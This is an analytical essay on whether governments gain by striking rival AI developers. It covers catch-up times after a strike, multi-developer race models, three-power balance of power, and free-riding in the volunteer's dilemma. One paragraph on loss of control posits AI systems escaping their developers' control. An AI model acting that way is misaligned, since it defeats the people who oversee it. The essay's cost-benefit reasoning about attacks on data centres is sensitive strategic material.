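A government may want to strike to gain time even if it expects its rival to rebuild. Suppose the loss it fears comes when the first holder reaches some level of capability. A strike on the leader then delays that loss by the length of the setback or by the leader's lead over the next holder, whichever is smaller. If the strike sets the leader back 24 months but the runner-up is only six months behind, the striker gains six months, a quarter of what the same strike would gain if the leader had no competitor.

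Striking anyone but the leader gains no time. To gain more than six months, the striker would also have to hit the runner-up, and how far the third holder trails the leader would then limit the delay. Open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so striking a leading developer might only briefly delay the spread of its latest capabilities.

This rule treats the runner-up's lag as the time it needs to catch up, and the two can differ. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

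T = ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. This is longer than the original lag by a factor of (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, if the follower had been keeping pace. Without diffusion the factor is 1, and a six-month lag takes six months to close. If diffusion supplies half the follower's progress, u is 1 and the same lag takes 8.3 months.

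In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. On these figures, the 24-month setback would gain the attacker 12 months instead of six. Gan inferred the 81% by taking the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finding the share of diffusion that would fit them.

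The result also depends heavily on compute. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. This takes less than six months because computing power keeps growing, so the follower has more than the leader had at the same stage.

In Gan's model, the leader stops advancing, but followers can still learn from it. A strike might also prevent that learning. In the simplest version of the model, where research speeds are constant, a follower with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time would need about 29 months if it had to rely on its own research. The target would then recover first, so the strike would gain the full 24 months of delay. But published papers and downloaded weights would survive, so a real strike would probably stop only part of the diffusion.

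The value of a strike also depends on how advanced the feared capability is. Gan considers a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes the leader's old position after 12 months, but its research is so slow that the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, after 39.6 months instead of 18. A government that feared the capability the leader already had would gain 12 months from the halt, while one that feared only the final stage would gain almost 22. The leader's delay is shorter than 36 months because its stock of chips keeps growing during the halt, which would not happen if a strike had destroyed them.

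### Which assumption fits which fear?

A government that fears domination by another state has to predict what the other holders would do. If any of them might dominate it, the formula for one shared loss applies. If they would prevent one another from dominating anybody, a strike could make matters worse. Patell and Guest mention deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities as one way to avoid a decisive advantage. In either case, only holders with substantial compute matter much, because a small state with a downloaded model and a few hundred chips is unlikely to dominate a great power or restrain one.

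Many small groups could also misuse advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that widely available AI with hacking and virology skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that dangerous capabilities will spread gradually from the major laboratories to vastly more actors. For crimes such as hacking and fraud, the assumption of separate damage fits best. The gain from a strike then doesn't fall as N grows, but it is very small to begin with. If a group has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, the striker gains 0.8 and loses 15 by attacking it.

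An engineered pandemic is closer to a single loss that everyone shares, since one successful attack could be enough to cause it. Stopping one group prevents that loss only if all the others fail. If 1,000 groups each have a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that all the others fail is only 37%, so stopping one group raises the chance of avoiding a pandemic by about 0.04 percentage points. Attacking a single rival state would therefore do almost nothing to prevent misuse unless that state was supplying the other groups.

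The third fear is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that face a common disaster. The risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and public preparation improve. Removing the trailing firm would therefore leave the risk unchanged, while removing the leader would lower the frontier to the runner-up's position. If both firms were advancing at full speed, six months apart, removing the leader would give safety work six extra months to catch up, as the delay rule predicts.

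*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes instead that the risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, with disaster occurring at some unknown level of capability. Once one firm has passed a level safely, a second firm can reach it without adding any risk. A strike on the leader would therefore undo none of the risk already taken, and could only postpone the next untested steps until somebody else was ready to take them.

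Both papers treat the danger as a property of the frontier. If each developer's system could escape control from a separate cause, the formula for one shared loss would fit better. If every developer used the same flawed method, their systems might all fail in the same way, and stopping one developer would achieve only a delay.

### Race models with more than two players

Most formal models of an AI race have only two players, so they cannot show what happens when a strike leaves a third player untouched. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AI able to replace people on most economic and military tasks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage and pre-emptive strikes between the United States and China, and treats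 proliferation as a danger both countries share without adding new players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves to future work both a game with more players and a race that continues after the first success.

Leaving out theft is a serious omission. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people acted out an AI race, and the theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in all of them.

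*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was an early paper to vary the number of competitors. In its model, each of n teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so a team can improve its chances by taking less care. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every team regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/n, as long as μ is less than n.

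*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that varies the number of developers. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more speeds up its progress, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every laboratory. In the main version, Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories, so adding one raises the risk only if the laboratories speed up. The table compares Gan's results with those of Armstrong and colleagues for μ = 1.

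| Developers | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues | Chance of disaster, Gan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% |

In both models, having four developers instead of five makes little or no difference, while having two instead of three lowers the risk by 17 or 22 percentage points. The close match between the columns is partly luck, since both sets of numbers depend on arbitrary choices. The pattern resembles that of the N-holder formula, but here it arises because developers with fewer competitors take more care or slow down. In Gan's model, laboratories use half their compute for capability research when there are three of them and 11% when there are two.

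Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, which is close to the assumption of one shared loss. At the speed where three laboratories together create a 75% chance of catastrophe, one alone would create a chance of about 37%. If the others did not change their speed, removing one of three laboratories would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, removing one of two would lower it by 23, and removing the last would lower it by 37. The N-holder formula gives the same figures when q = 0.37 and the strike always works.

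Adding competitors can make a race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. When μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. A strike that removes a competitor could therefore raise the risk in such a race.

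The spread of knowledge can also slow a race. If every laboratory in Gan's model published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is a limiting case, because real releases come late and leave much out. In a model from *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise to stay out of one kind of technology. An actor considering a strike would overlook such arrangements if it treated every transfer of knowledge as a new threat.

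Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms. When there are more firms, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety, which raises the risk of disaster. This result supports mergers more clearly than strikes, because a merger keeps the resources in use while a strike destroys some of them. Giving each firm more resources can make a disaster more or less likely in the model, depending on the size of the market.

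The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that firms may race even when they expect the result to be harmful on average. A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so, as Dziuda explains in the article, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning weakens the case for a strike, because stopping one participant does little good if the others continue, whether that participant drops out or an attacker stops it.

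These models compare races that began with different numbers of developers. None describes an attack in the middle of a race, after which the survivors might arm themselves or hide their work instead of slowing down.

### Where the N-holder model is weak

The model keeps q fixed, but holders may take more risks when they fall behind. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. A strike that puts a determined rival behind might therefore make it more reckless, although a laboratory game is weak evidence about how governments behave.

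There is even less evidence on how behavior changes with the number of competitors. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a similar game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models also failed to keep track of the game, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do.

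The striker's losses probably change with N too. Other holders may retaliate if they expect to be next, or they may welcome the attack. The striker seldom knows how many holders there are. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the target is the only holder and an even chance that there are four. The expected gain is the average of 40 and 5, or 22.5, which is more than the loss of 15. If it used the average number of holders, 2.5, it would calculate a gain of 14 and hold back. Uncertainty about how far a capability has spread can therefore favour a strike, because most of the expected gain comes from the possibility that the target is the only holder.

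Finally, the model compares striking only with doing nothing. Suppose that for the same cost of 15 the government could build defences that reduce the loss from any successful holder by a fifth. The defences would save 10 against a lone rival, far less than the 40 a strike would gain. With three holders, they would save 17.5, while a strike on one would gain 10. Defences work against every holder, including ones the government doesn't know about. For example, replacing weak cryptography protects a bank's records from anyone who learns how to break it.

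## Does a strike on one rival strengthen the others?

In the N-holder model, a strike on one holder does not change the others. This is often right in absolute terms, since bombing one country adds no chips or weapons to another. But what a state can demand depends on its strength relative to its rivals, and when two powers weaken each other, a third that stays out becomes stronger relative to both.

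### An example with three powers

Suppose three powers have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and the first attacks the second. In a less destructive war, the first loses 5 and the second loses 15. In a more destructive war, the first loses 15 and the second loses 25. The table shows each power's remaining strength, with its share of the total in brackets.

| | First (striker) | Second (target) | Third (bystander) |
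|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 40 (40%) | 35 (35%) | 25 (25%) |
| After a cheap war | 35 (44%) | 20 (25%) | 25 (31%) |
| After a costly war | 25 (42%) | 10 (17%) | 25 (42%) |

The striker's share rises in both wars, but in the costly one the striker loses its entire lead over the bystander. That lead depends only on the striker's own losses, because damage to the target shrinks the total and so raises the striker's and the bystander's shares in the same proportion. Once the striker has lost 15, it is level with the bystander, whether the target has lost 10 or 35.

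The striker's share of the total still matters if the other two might join forces, because it measures the striker's strength relative to both of them combined. A striker with share s that loses a and destroys b raises its share when b is greater than a(1 − s)/s. With 40% of the total, it must destroy more than 1.5 times what it loses, and it does so in both wars. With 10%, it would have to destroy more than nine times what it loses.

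How much the striker loses depends largely on the target's ability to hit back. Karl Mueller, lead author of RAND's *Striking First*, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that only large-scale bombing could cripple the American AI industry. The US nuclear arsenal, he argues, may do much to deter such an attack. The attacker would lose less by using untraceable sabotage, but this would probably also do less damage.

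The bystander may suffer too, for example if it bought its chips from one of the countries at war. After the less destructive war, its share is still higher than before unless it loses more than 6.7 of its 25.

A striker does much better if it can take over what it defeats. If the first power won the low-loss war and absorbed the target's remaining 20, it would have 55 against the bystander's 25. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models kingdoms that grow this way, and the winner's expansion is slow and uncertain at first, then speeds up. But a missile that destroys a data centre gives the attacker no new resources for its next war.

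### Would the third power stay out?

Some argue that the third power would step in at once. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) summarises the political scientist Harrison Wagner's 1986 argument that if three powers are roughly equal and one seizes another's resources, the third cannot make up the difference. The third power must therefore rescue the victim, and because everyone knows this, nobody attacks.

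Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a similar idea for any number of countries, and in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987) they applied it to countries that grow at different rates. In their basic theory, governments want as many resources as possible but put survival first. War moves resources from losers to winners without destroying any, and the side with more resources always wins. Countries can form a coalition to threaten another and divide its resources. The threatened country can propose a different coalition or buy off one of its opponents.

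A country with more than half of all resources could conquer everyone else, so the others try to keep any country from getting that much. A country with exactly half is safe, because the rest combined can only match it. Suppose three countries hold 40, 35 and 25 of 100 units of resources, and the largest and smallest threaten the middle one. The middle country can prevent war by giving 10 units to the largest, which then has 50. The largest could get no more by fighting, because the smallest would insist on the other 50 to be safe afterwards. The middle country survives with 25 units.

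Unequal growth upsets this settlement. If the country with 50 grows by 4% a year and the others by 2%, after one year it has 52 to their combined 51 and can conquer them both. Without the payment, the others have more time. If the three start with 40, 35 and 25, and the first grows by 10% a year while the other two grow by 2%, the first passes half the total in the sixth year. Under the model's rules, the other two must attack before then or not at all, unless the first keeps giving away enough of its gains to stay at or below half.

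A joint attack could leave the two attackers unsafe from each other. To be safe, they would need 50 each, so the weaker would have to get 25 of the loser's 40 and the stronger only 15. Even then, if one of them grew faster, the slower one would have helped destroy the only country that could have protected it.

In practice, a rescue also depends on timing. Nakao (2020), in *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, models a third state that has its own dispute with the striker and can join the war or wait. Let q be its chance of beating the striker if it joins now. If it waits, it will face a striker that has won its first war, with probability p, or lost it. The third state's chance of winning is then q₁ after a victory by the striker and q₂ after a defeat. It joins now if

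p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂ < q.

Suppose p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and q₂ = 0.7. If a victorious striker could use its full strength against the third state, q₁ might be 0.3. Waiting then gives the third state a 42% chance of winning, so it joins the war. If victory would leave the striker badly weakened, q₁ might be 0.45. Waiting then gives the third state a 52.5% chance, so it stays out. The third state is therefore most likely to stay out when the striker expects to be badly weakened by victory, which is also when staying out benefits the third state most.

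Nakao points to the Napoleonic Wars, in which Russia challenged France while resistance in Spain and Portugal kept French armies busy. Another version of the model describes a state that attacks one neighbour to free its forces for use against another, as Germany hoped to do in 1914 by defeating France before Russia was ready. Such a strike can strengthen the striker against the bystander. A state with 40 units of strength that keeps 20 on guard against its neighbour has only 20 to use elsewhere, so even after losing 5 in defeating the neighbour, it might have more to use against the bystander than before.

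### Does a third party make war more likely?

Formal theorists disagree about whether bargaining among three states can end in war. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin models three states that bargain once and hide nothing from one another. They always avoid war, although the threat of it determines who allies with whom. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) finds that war can occur among three states even when they hide nothing and can all keep their promises. If Gallop is right, the familiar claim that some deal would always leave every state better off than fighting holds only for two states.

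*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) adds time by modeling N countries that bargain repeatedly, with full information about one another. Each country's military strength changes, partly by chance and partly depending on how much it consumes, which is an outcome of the game. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them.

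More patient states are more willing to go to war because, as in Fearon's model, the benefits of victory can last for ever. Suppose a state would gain 0.1 every year from winning but lose 2 by fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly gains are worth a total of 1 today, so the state keeps the peace. A more patient state, with a discount factor of 0.99, values them at 10 and fights.

When countries are less patient, peace is easier to sustain if they are equally strong or if some mechanism preserves whatever inequality exists. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect, so a government can't assume that the world will be more peaceful with one fewer rival. It has to consider how evenly matched the survivors would be and whether their ranking would last. In AI the ranking is unlikely to last long, because followers can copy leaders within months.

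### When one of three powers collapses

Motin rejects Wagner's optimistic view and argues that systems of three great powers are the most prone to war, because any two can combine to crush the third, which has nobody else to turn to. Motin also expects the two weaker powers to ally against the strongest, and illustrates this with three states with strengths of 9, 6 and 3 that divide what they capture.

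| Alliance | Strongest (9) | Middle (6) | Weakest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest and middle defeat weakest | 11 | 7 | defeated |
| Strongest and weakest defeat middle | 13 | defeated | 5 |
| Middle and weakest defeat strongest | defeated | 12 | 6 |

The weakest power does best by joining the middle one, but it then faces a partner twice its size. As Motin acknowledges, its real interest is in all three powers surviving. The example also assumes that the two weaker powers would win, but their combined strength only equals that of the strongest, so under Niou and Ordeshook's rules neither side could defeat the other.

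Motin claims that if one of three powers suddenly collapses, the other two have a strong incentive to seize as much of it as they can, because whichever arrives late may face an imbalance it can't correct. A successful preventive strike could therefore start a contest between the striker and the bystander over what is left of the target.

The evidence comes from three ancient systems, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in China in the third and sixth centuries AD. Motin chose them because they differ in almost everything except the number of great powers. Three cases is a small sample, and none involved nuclear weapons. The prizes were mainly land and people, whereas a strike on an AI developer might leave engineers, undamaged chips and former customers for others to take. A neutral country would probably find it easier to recruit those engineers than the country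 that bombed their workplace.

### Bystanders with copies and computing power

The United States hosts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, China 10% and the rest of the world 18%. Suppose an American strike destroyed half of China's computing power and retaliation destroyed a tenth of America's. The American share would rise to about 74%, China's would fall to 6%, and the rest of the world's would rise to about 21%. The bystanders' gain would matter little to the United States, and it would be divided among many countries.

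A Chinese attack on the United States, by contrast, could reduce both countries' shares and increase only the share of the countries that stayed out. Suppose it destroyed 20 of America's 72 points and cost China 5 of its own 10. China would have destroyed four times as much as it lost, yet its share would fall from 10% to less than 7%. The American share would fall from 72% to 69%, and the rest of the world's would rise from 18% to 24%.

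The bystanders would also keep every model they had downloaded, including those the target had published. A bystander with spare chips could start serving the target's former customers at once, perhaps with the target's own models. The few bystanders with both downloaded models and spare chips therefore stand to gain the most, though they would gain less if the strike cut off their main source of new models.

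Copying also changes the peaceful settlement in Niou and Ordeshook's theory, where a country weakens itself by giving resources to another. A developer that hands over its model weights still has them. A threatened state could therefore give a bystander its weights in exchange for help, with little immediate loss to itself, and the striker would then face a stronger third power.

A would-be striker should count the bystanders' gains among its own losses, as part of c in the N-holder formula. In the earlier two-holder example, the striker gained 20 and lost 15, so the strike would no longer be worthwhile if the other holder's rise harmed the striker by more than 5. The bystander has little reason to share the burden of a war that benefits it anyway.

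A bystander's gain can help the striker if the two are firm allies. If the power of 25 is such an ally, the two together hold 65% of the total before the war, 75% after the less damaging war and 83% after the more damaging one. However, the striker becomes less dominant within the alliance. In Krainin's model, stronger allies make threats against outsiders more credible but also demand a larger share of what the alliance obtains.

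Bystanders may also be too weak to benefit. If 25 states of strength 1 replaced the single power of strength 25, each state's share of total power would rise from 1% to only 1.7% in the war with heavy losses, while the striker would hold 42%. They could challenge the striker only by acting together. Most people and companies that hold a downloaded model are even weaker than these states.

Nuclear weapons limit what a bystander can do with its gains. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would give a state only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could respond to a serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. If so, a nuclear-armed striker would have less to fear from a bystander that had moved ahead, but it would also have had less to fear from the rival it attacked.

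### Following the leader instead of attacking it

A state that trails in AI may prefer to let the leader develop the technology first and then copy it. Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that China might choose this "fast follower" strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people. Chinese leaders might let the United States get there first if they expected to use the technology better. An attack would then be counterproductive, and China would prioritize espionage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

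The follower's reliance on the leader strengthens this argument. In Gan's main example, a follower cut off from the leader's knowledge would slow to about a fifth of its initial speed. Other followers with more compute or better research of their own might then overtake it.

But a follower has to believe that it can catch up before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it widely. If AI research is now speeding up, a follower may have less time than Mueller assumed. The leader might also guard its secrets better.

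Mueller recalls that desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders might plausibly feel the same if they faced decisive defeat in the AI race. Their beliefs about the race would matter more than the technical facts. Mueller suggests that a losing state might then accept damage to itself to do more damage to the leading state.

By the usual chess values, that means losing 5 points to destroy 9. If the power with 35 made this trade with the power with 40, they would have 30 and 31 left, so the attacker would almost have caught the leader. But the attacker's share of the total would fall from 35% to 34.9%. The leader's share would fall by about four percentage points, and the third power's would rise by about as much.

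## Who would pay for a strike that benefits many states?

A third power can gain from a war it stays out of, and it gains more if it feared the target. A state that bombs an AI developer pays for the attack and faces the retaliation, but every other state that the developer threatened becomes safer too. Economists call this safety a public good, because the attacker can't exclude other states from it and one state's safety doesn't reduce another's. If every threatened state hopes to free-ride, meaning to enjoy the benefit without contributing to it, none of them will strike.

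The American air raid on Libya in April 1986 exposed the United States and Britain to reprisals but may have made other countries safer too. The United States blamed Libya for bombing a discotheque in West Berlin. Only 62 of the 231 people injured there were American, yet only the United States retaliated (Lee and Sandler 1989, *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists*). Some of its bombers took off from British bases. In the two weeks after the raid, at least 42 terrorist incidents, including threats and hoaxes, targeted American or British interests, about five times the usual number. International terrorist incidents in Europe then fell from 218 in 1985 to 156 in 1986 and 150 in 1987. Other causes may have contributed, but to whatever extent the raid was responsible, countries that had taken no part in it also benefited.

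A striker may also get benefits that other states don't. Lee and Sandler mention approval at home, training for the striker's armed forces, and the diversion of later attacks towards countries that did not retaliate. In a contest over AI, a striker that competed with the target might win the target's customers. These private gains reduce the temptation to wait for another state to strike, and most of the models below leave them out.

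### Fighting a common enemy

The closest formal literature is about governments that face the same terrorist group. It calls measures such as destroying training camps or freezing funds "pre-emption" even when no particular attack is imminent. Much of what it describes is therefore prevention.

*Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) describes a game between two countries facing a terrorist group. A country that attacks the group bears a cost of c and brings both countries a benefit of B, where c is larger than B but smaller than 2B. A country that defends its own territory gains more than it spends, but diverts terrorists to the other country. The table gives the first country's payoffs, with invented numbers that fit these conditions. An attack costs 15 and brings each country 10, while defence costs 4, brings the defender 6 and lowers the other country's payoff by 5.

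| First country's choice | Second country attacks | Second country does nothing | Second country defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the group | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Defend itself | 12 | 2 | −3 |

Each country does best by defending itself, whatever the other does. Both therefore defend and lose 3 each, although each would gain 5 if both attacked. No other pair of choices has a lower combined payoff.

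Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, find that governments tend to do too little to attack a shared enemy and often do too much to defend themselves. Sandler and Siqueira report that this result holds even when countries can do both at once, because they still choose defence alone. It can fail when terrorists direct most of their attacks at one country. That country may then benefit enough from attacking the group to do so by itself, and the others benefit without contributing.

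In *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009) model which of two countries will attack a terrorist group that threatens both. The countries first decide how much to attack the group and then how much to defend themselves. If each unit of defence costs the first country three times as much as the second, the first suffers 75% of the terrorist damage, and each country spends the equivalent of about 19% of the total damage on defence. For every 100 units of damage the group can do, the first country therefore loses about 94 and the second about 44, including defence spending. If reducing the threat by 100 units costs either country 60, only the first will do it. The first would still be the one to act if attacking cost it 80 and the second only 60.

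The country that acts need not be the one best at attacking. A country is also more likely to act if terrorists prefer it as a target or if it has many interests abroad, which defences at home don't protect. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler think this explains why the United States and Britain acted after the attacks of September 2001, while Switzerland and Austria, which are easier to defend and have little ability to fight abroad, did not. They chose these examples knowing how each country had behaved, so the fit is only modest support for their model. If the model applies to AI, the state most likely to strike is one that is hard to defend and particularly threatened by the rival.

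Retaliation makes free-riding worse. *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation* (Siqueira and Sandler, 2007) considers a case in which a second terrorist group attacks whichever country fights the first group harder. Voters in each country may therefore elect a leader who is less willing to fight than they are, hoping that the other country will do more of the fighting and suffer more of the retaliation. When voters in both countries do this, both governments fight less and both countries can end up worse off. The problem disappears if the terrorists threaten only one country. Spain took part in the campaign against al-Qaida until bombs on Madrid trains killed 191 people in March 2004 and a new government came to power.

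Having one country move first doesn't solve the problem either. Sandler and Siqueira show that a leader that expects others to do less when it does more will cut its own effort to leave more of the work to them. The followers do more, but not enough to make up the difference, so total effort falls.

### States that shelter the target

Lee and Sandler argue that a threatened state harms others more than a free rider does when it offers terrorists a safe haven in return for a promise to attack elsewhere. They call such a state a paid rider because it is rewarded for undoing the protection that others provide. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused Greece of making such an arrangement. In southern Africa, Mozambique sheltered the African National Congress, which was fighting the South African government, while South Africa had a similar arrangement with rebels fighting Mozambique. The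 two governments agreed in 1984 to stop, but the agreement broke down.

In paid riding, a state sells protection to terrorists instead of fighting them. Even a state that would benefit greatly from fighting them may benefit more from selling protection, so a strong interest in the outcome does not make it a reliable ally. Paid riding also discourages the state that would otherwise have attacked. If an attack loses half its effect because the target can take refuge elsewhere, a strike that would have been worth 20 to the striker is worth only 10, less than its cost of 15.

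A haven would be more useful to an AI developer than to a terrorist group, because a state could shelter a copy of the developer's model without admitting any people. In return, the host might ask for free use of the model or a promise that the developer's government would leave it alone. After a strike on the original data centres, the target would still have working weights and rented machines. The host would risk becoming the next target, and the promise might prove worthless. Lee and Sandler note that France had a reputation for accommodating Palestinian terrorists, but a group demanding the release of three prisoners still carried out a bombing campaign there in 1986.

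### Where the analogy with terrorism fails

Terrorists can retaliate against a country that attacks them, but they can't destroy it as a nuclear-armed state can. This difference matters in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's example of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan that they say was believed responsible for the 2008 massacre in Mumbai. India was the group's main target and was hard to defend, so their model implies that India should have attacked it. India had not done so in Pakistan because, they explain, the cost was extremely high, "maybe infinite", since an attack might start a nuclear war.

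India bombed a site inside nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2019 and struck several more in May 2025, and neither conflict became nuclear. But both conflicts began with attacks on what India described as militants' bases. A nuclear-armed government would have a much stronger reason to escalate if a rival struck the technology it expected to secure its future.

Even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a strike's other gains and costs. In the N-holder model, striking a lone rival gains 40 and costs 15, for a net gain of 25. If nuclear war would cost the striker 10,000, a one-in-400 chance of it adds 25 to the expected cost and cancels that net gain.

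The damage from a nuclear war would also reach states that had no part in the decision. States near a nuclear-armed target might therefore try to stop a strike, even if they feared the target's AI. In the terrorism models, by contrast, other countries gain from an attack on terrorists and usually want more of it. A strike on a major economy would also harm its trading partners, whereas few governments lose anything when someone destroys a terrorist training camp.

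### The volunteer's dilemma

In the two-country game above, neither country gained enough to attack alone. But free-riding can prevent a strike even when each state would rather strike alone than have no strike at all, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose M states decide at the same time whether to strike. Each gains b if at least one of them strikes, and further strikes add no benefit. A state that strikes loses c, which is less than b, so its net gain is b − c. A state that waits gains b if another state strikes and nothing otherwise.

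In a symmetric mixed equilibrium, all the states strike with the same probability, and each is equally well off striking or waiting. Let w be the probability that a state waits. Then

b − c = b(1 − w^(M − 1)), which gives w = (c/b)^(1/(M − 1)).

Nobody strikes if all M states wait. The probability of this is w^M, or

(c/b)^(M/(M − 1)).

The table uses c = 15 and the gains from the N-holder model, which are 40 for one holder, 20 for two and 10 for three. It assumes that every would-be striker gains the same amount.

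| Would-be strikers (M) | One holder (b = 40) | Two holders (b = 20) | Three holders (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1 |

With three would-be strikers, the chance that nobody strikes is 0.23 if there is one holder of the capability, 0.65 if there are two, and 1 if there are three. Adding would-be strikers beyond the first two has much less effect. With one or two holders, the chance that nobody strikes never exceeds c/b, the ratio of a strike's cost to its benefit, however many would-be strikers there are. That ratio is 0.375 for one holder and 0.75 for two.

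The spread of a capability therefore discourages a strike by lowering its value and by making each state more inclined to leave it to another. If only one state were threatened, it would certainly attack one of two holders of the capability, because it would gain 20 and lose 15. If two other states had the same interest, each of the three would strike only 13% of the time.

With three would-be strikers and one holder, each would-be striker can expect 25 on average, the same as if it struck for certain. The possible gain from letting another state strike is offset by the risk that none does. There is also a one in three chance that two or more states strike, in which case at least one of the strikes is unnecessary.

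### Which state would act?

The game also has M other equilibria, one for each state, in which that state strikes and the rest wait. If the others know that state A will strike, they have no reason to, and if A knows that they won't, it does best to strike. With one holder and three would-be strikers, the three together make a net gain of 105 in any of these equilibria, compared with 75 in the mixed equilibrium, but it is difficult for them to agree on which one will strike.

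Unequal costs can determine which state carries out the strike. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) had 328 students play a volunteer's dilemma in which some players could act at lower cost than others. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each player's chance of acting has to leave the other indifferent between acting and not acting, so the player with the higher cost acts more often. For example, if acting is worth 100 to both players and costs one 10 and the other 50, the equilibrium has the low-cost player acting 50% of the time and the high-cost player 90%. In the experiment, however, 95% of the low-cost players acted, compared with 19% of the high-cost players.

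This is closer to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate settle on whichever solution stands out. Here the player with the lowest cost stands out, and the others exploit its strength by leaving it to act. Governments can also talk to each other and watch each other's preparations, so they should find it easier than the students did to work out who will act.

A state may also strike because it knows that no other state will. If there are three holders and most states would gain 10 from a strike, none of those states will accept a loss of 15 to carry one out. But a state with four times as much at stake would gain 40, so it strikes.

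Suppose the states decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did, and each would gain more than c from a strike. The last state will strike if nobody else has. The earlier states know this, so they all wait, and the strike comes as late as possible. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) studies a related game in which several potential victims can each neutralise some raiders before they attack. In that game, the number of raids that follow depends critically on the order in which the victims decide.

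### What the experiments show

People free-ride less than the mixed equilibrium predicts. When five players in Diekmann's experiment had equal costs of 50 and gains of 100, 72% of participants waited, compared with the predicted 84%. In a group of five, that difference would lower the chance that nobody acts from 42% to 19%.

According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often. However, in *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested groups of three to about 100 people and found that individuals' willingness to volunteer did not change steadily with group size.

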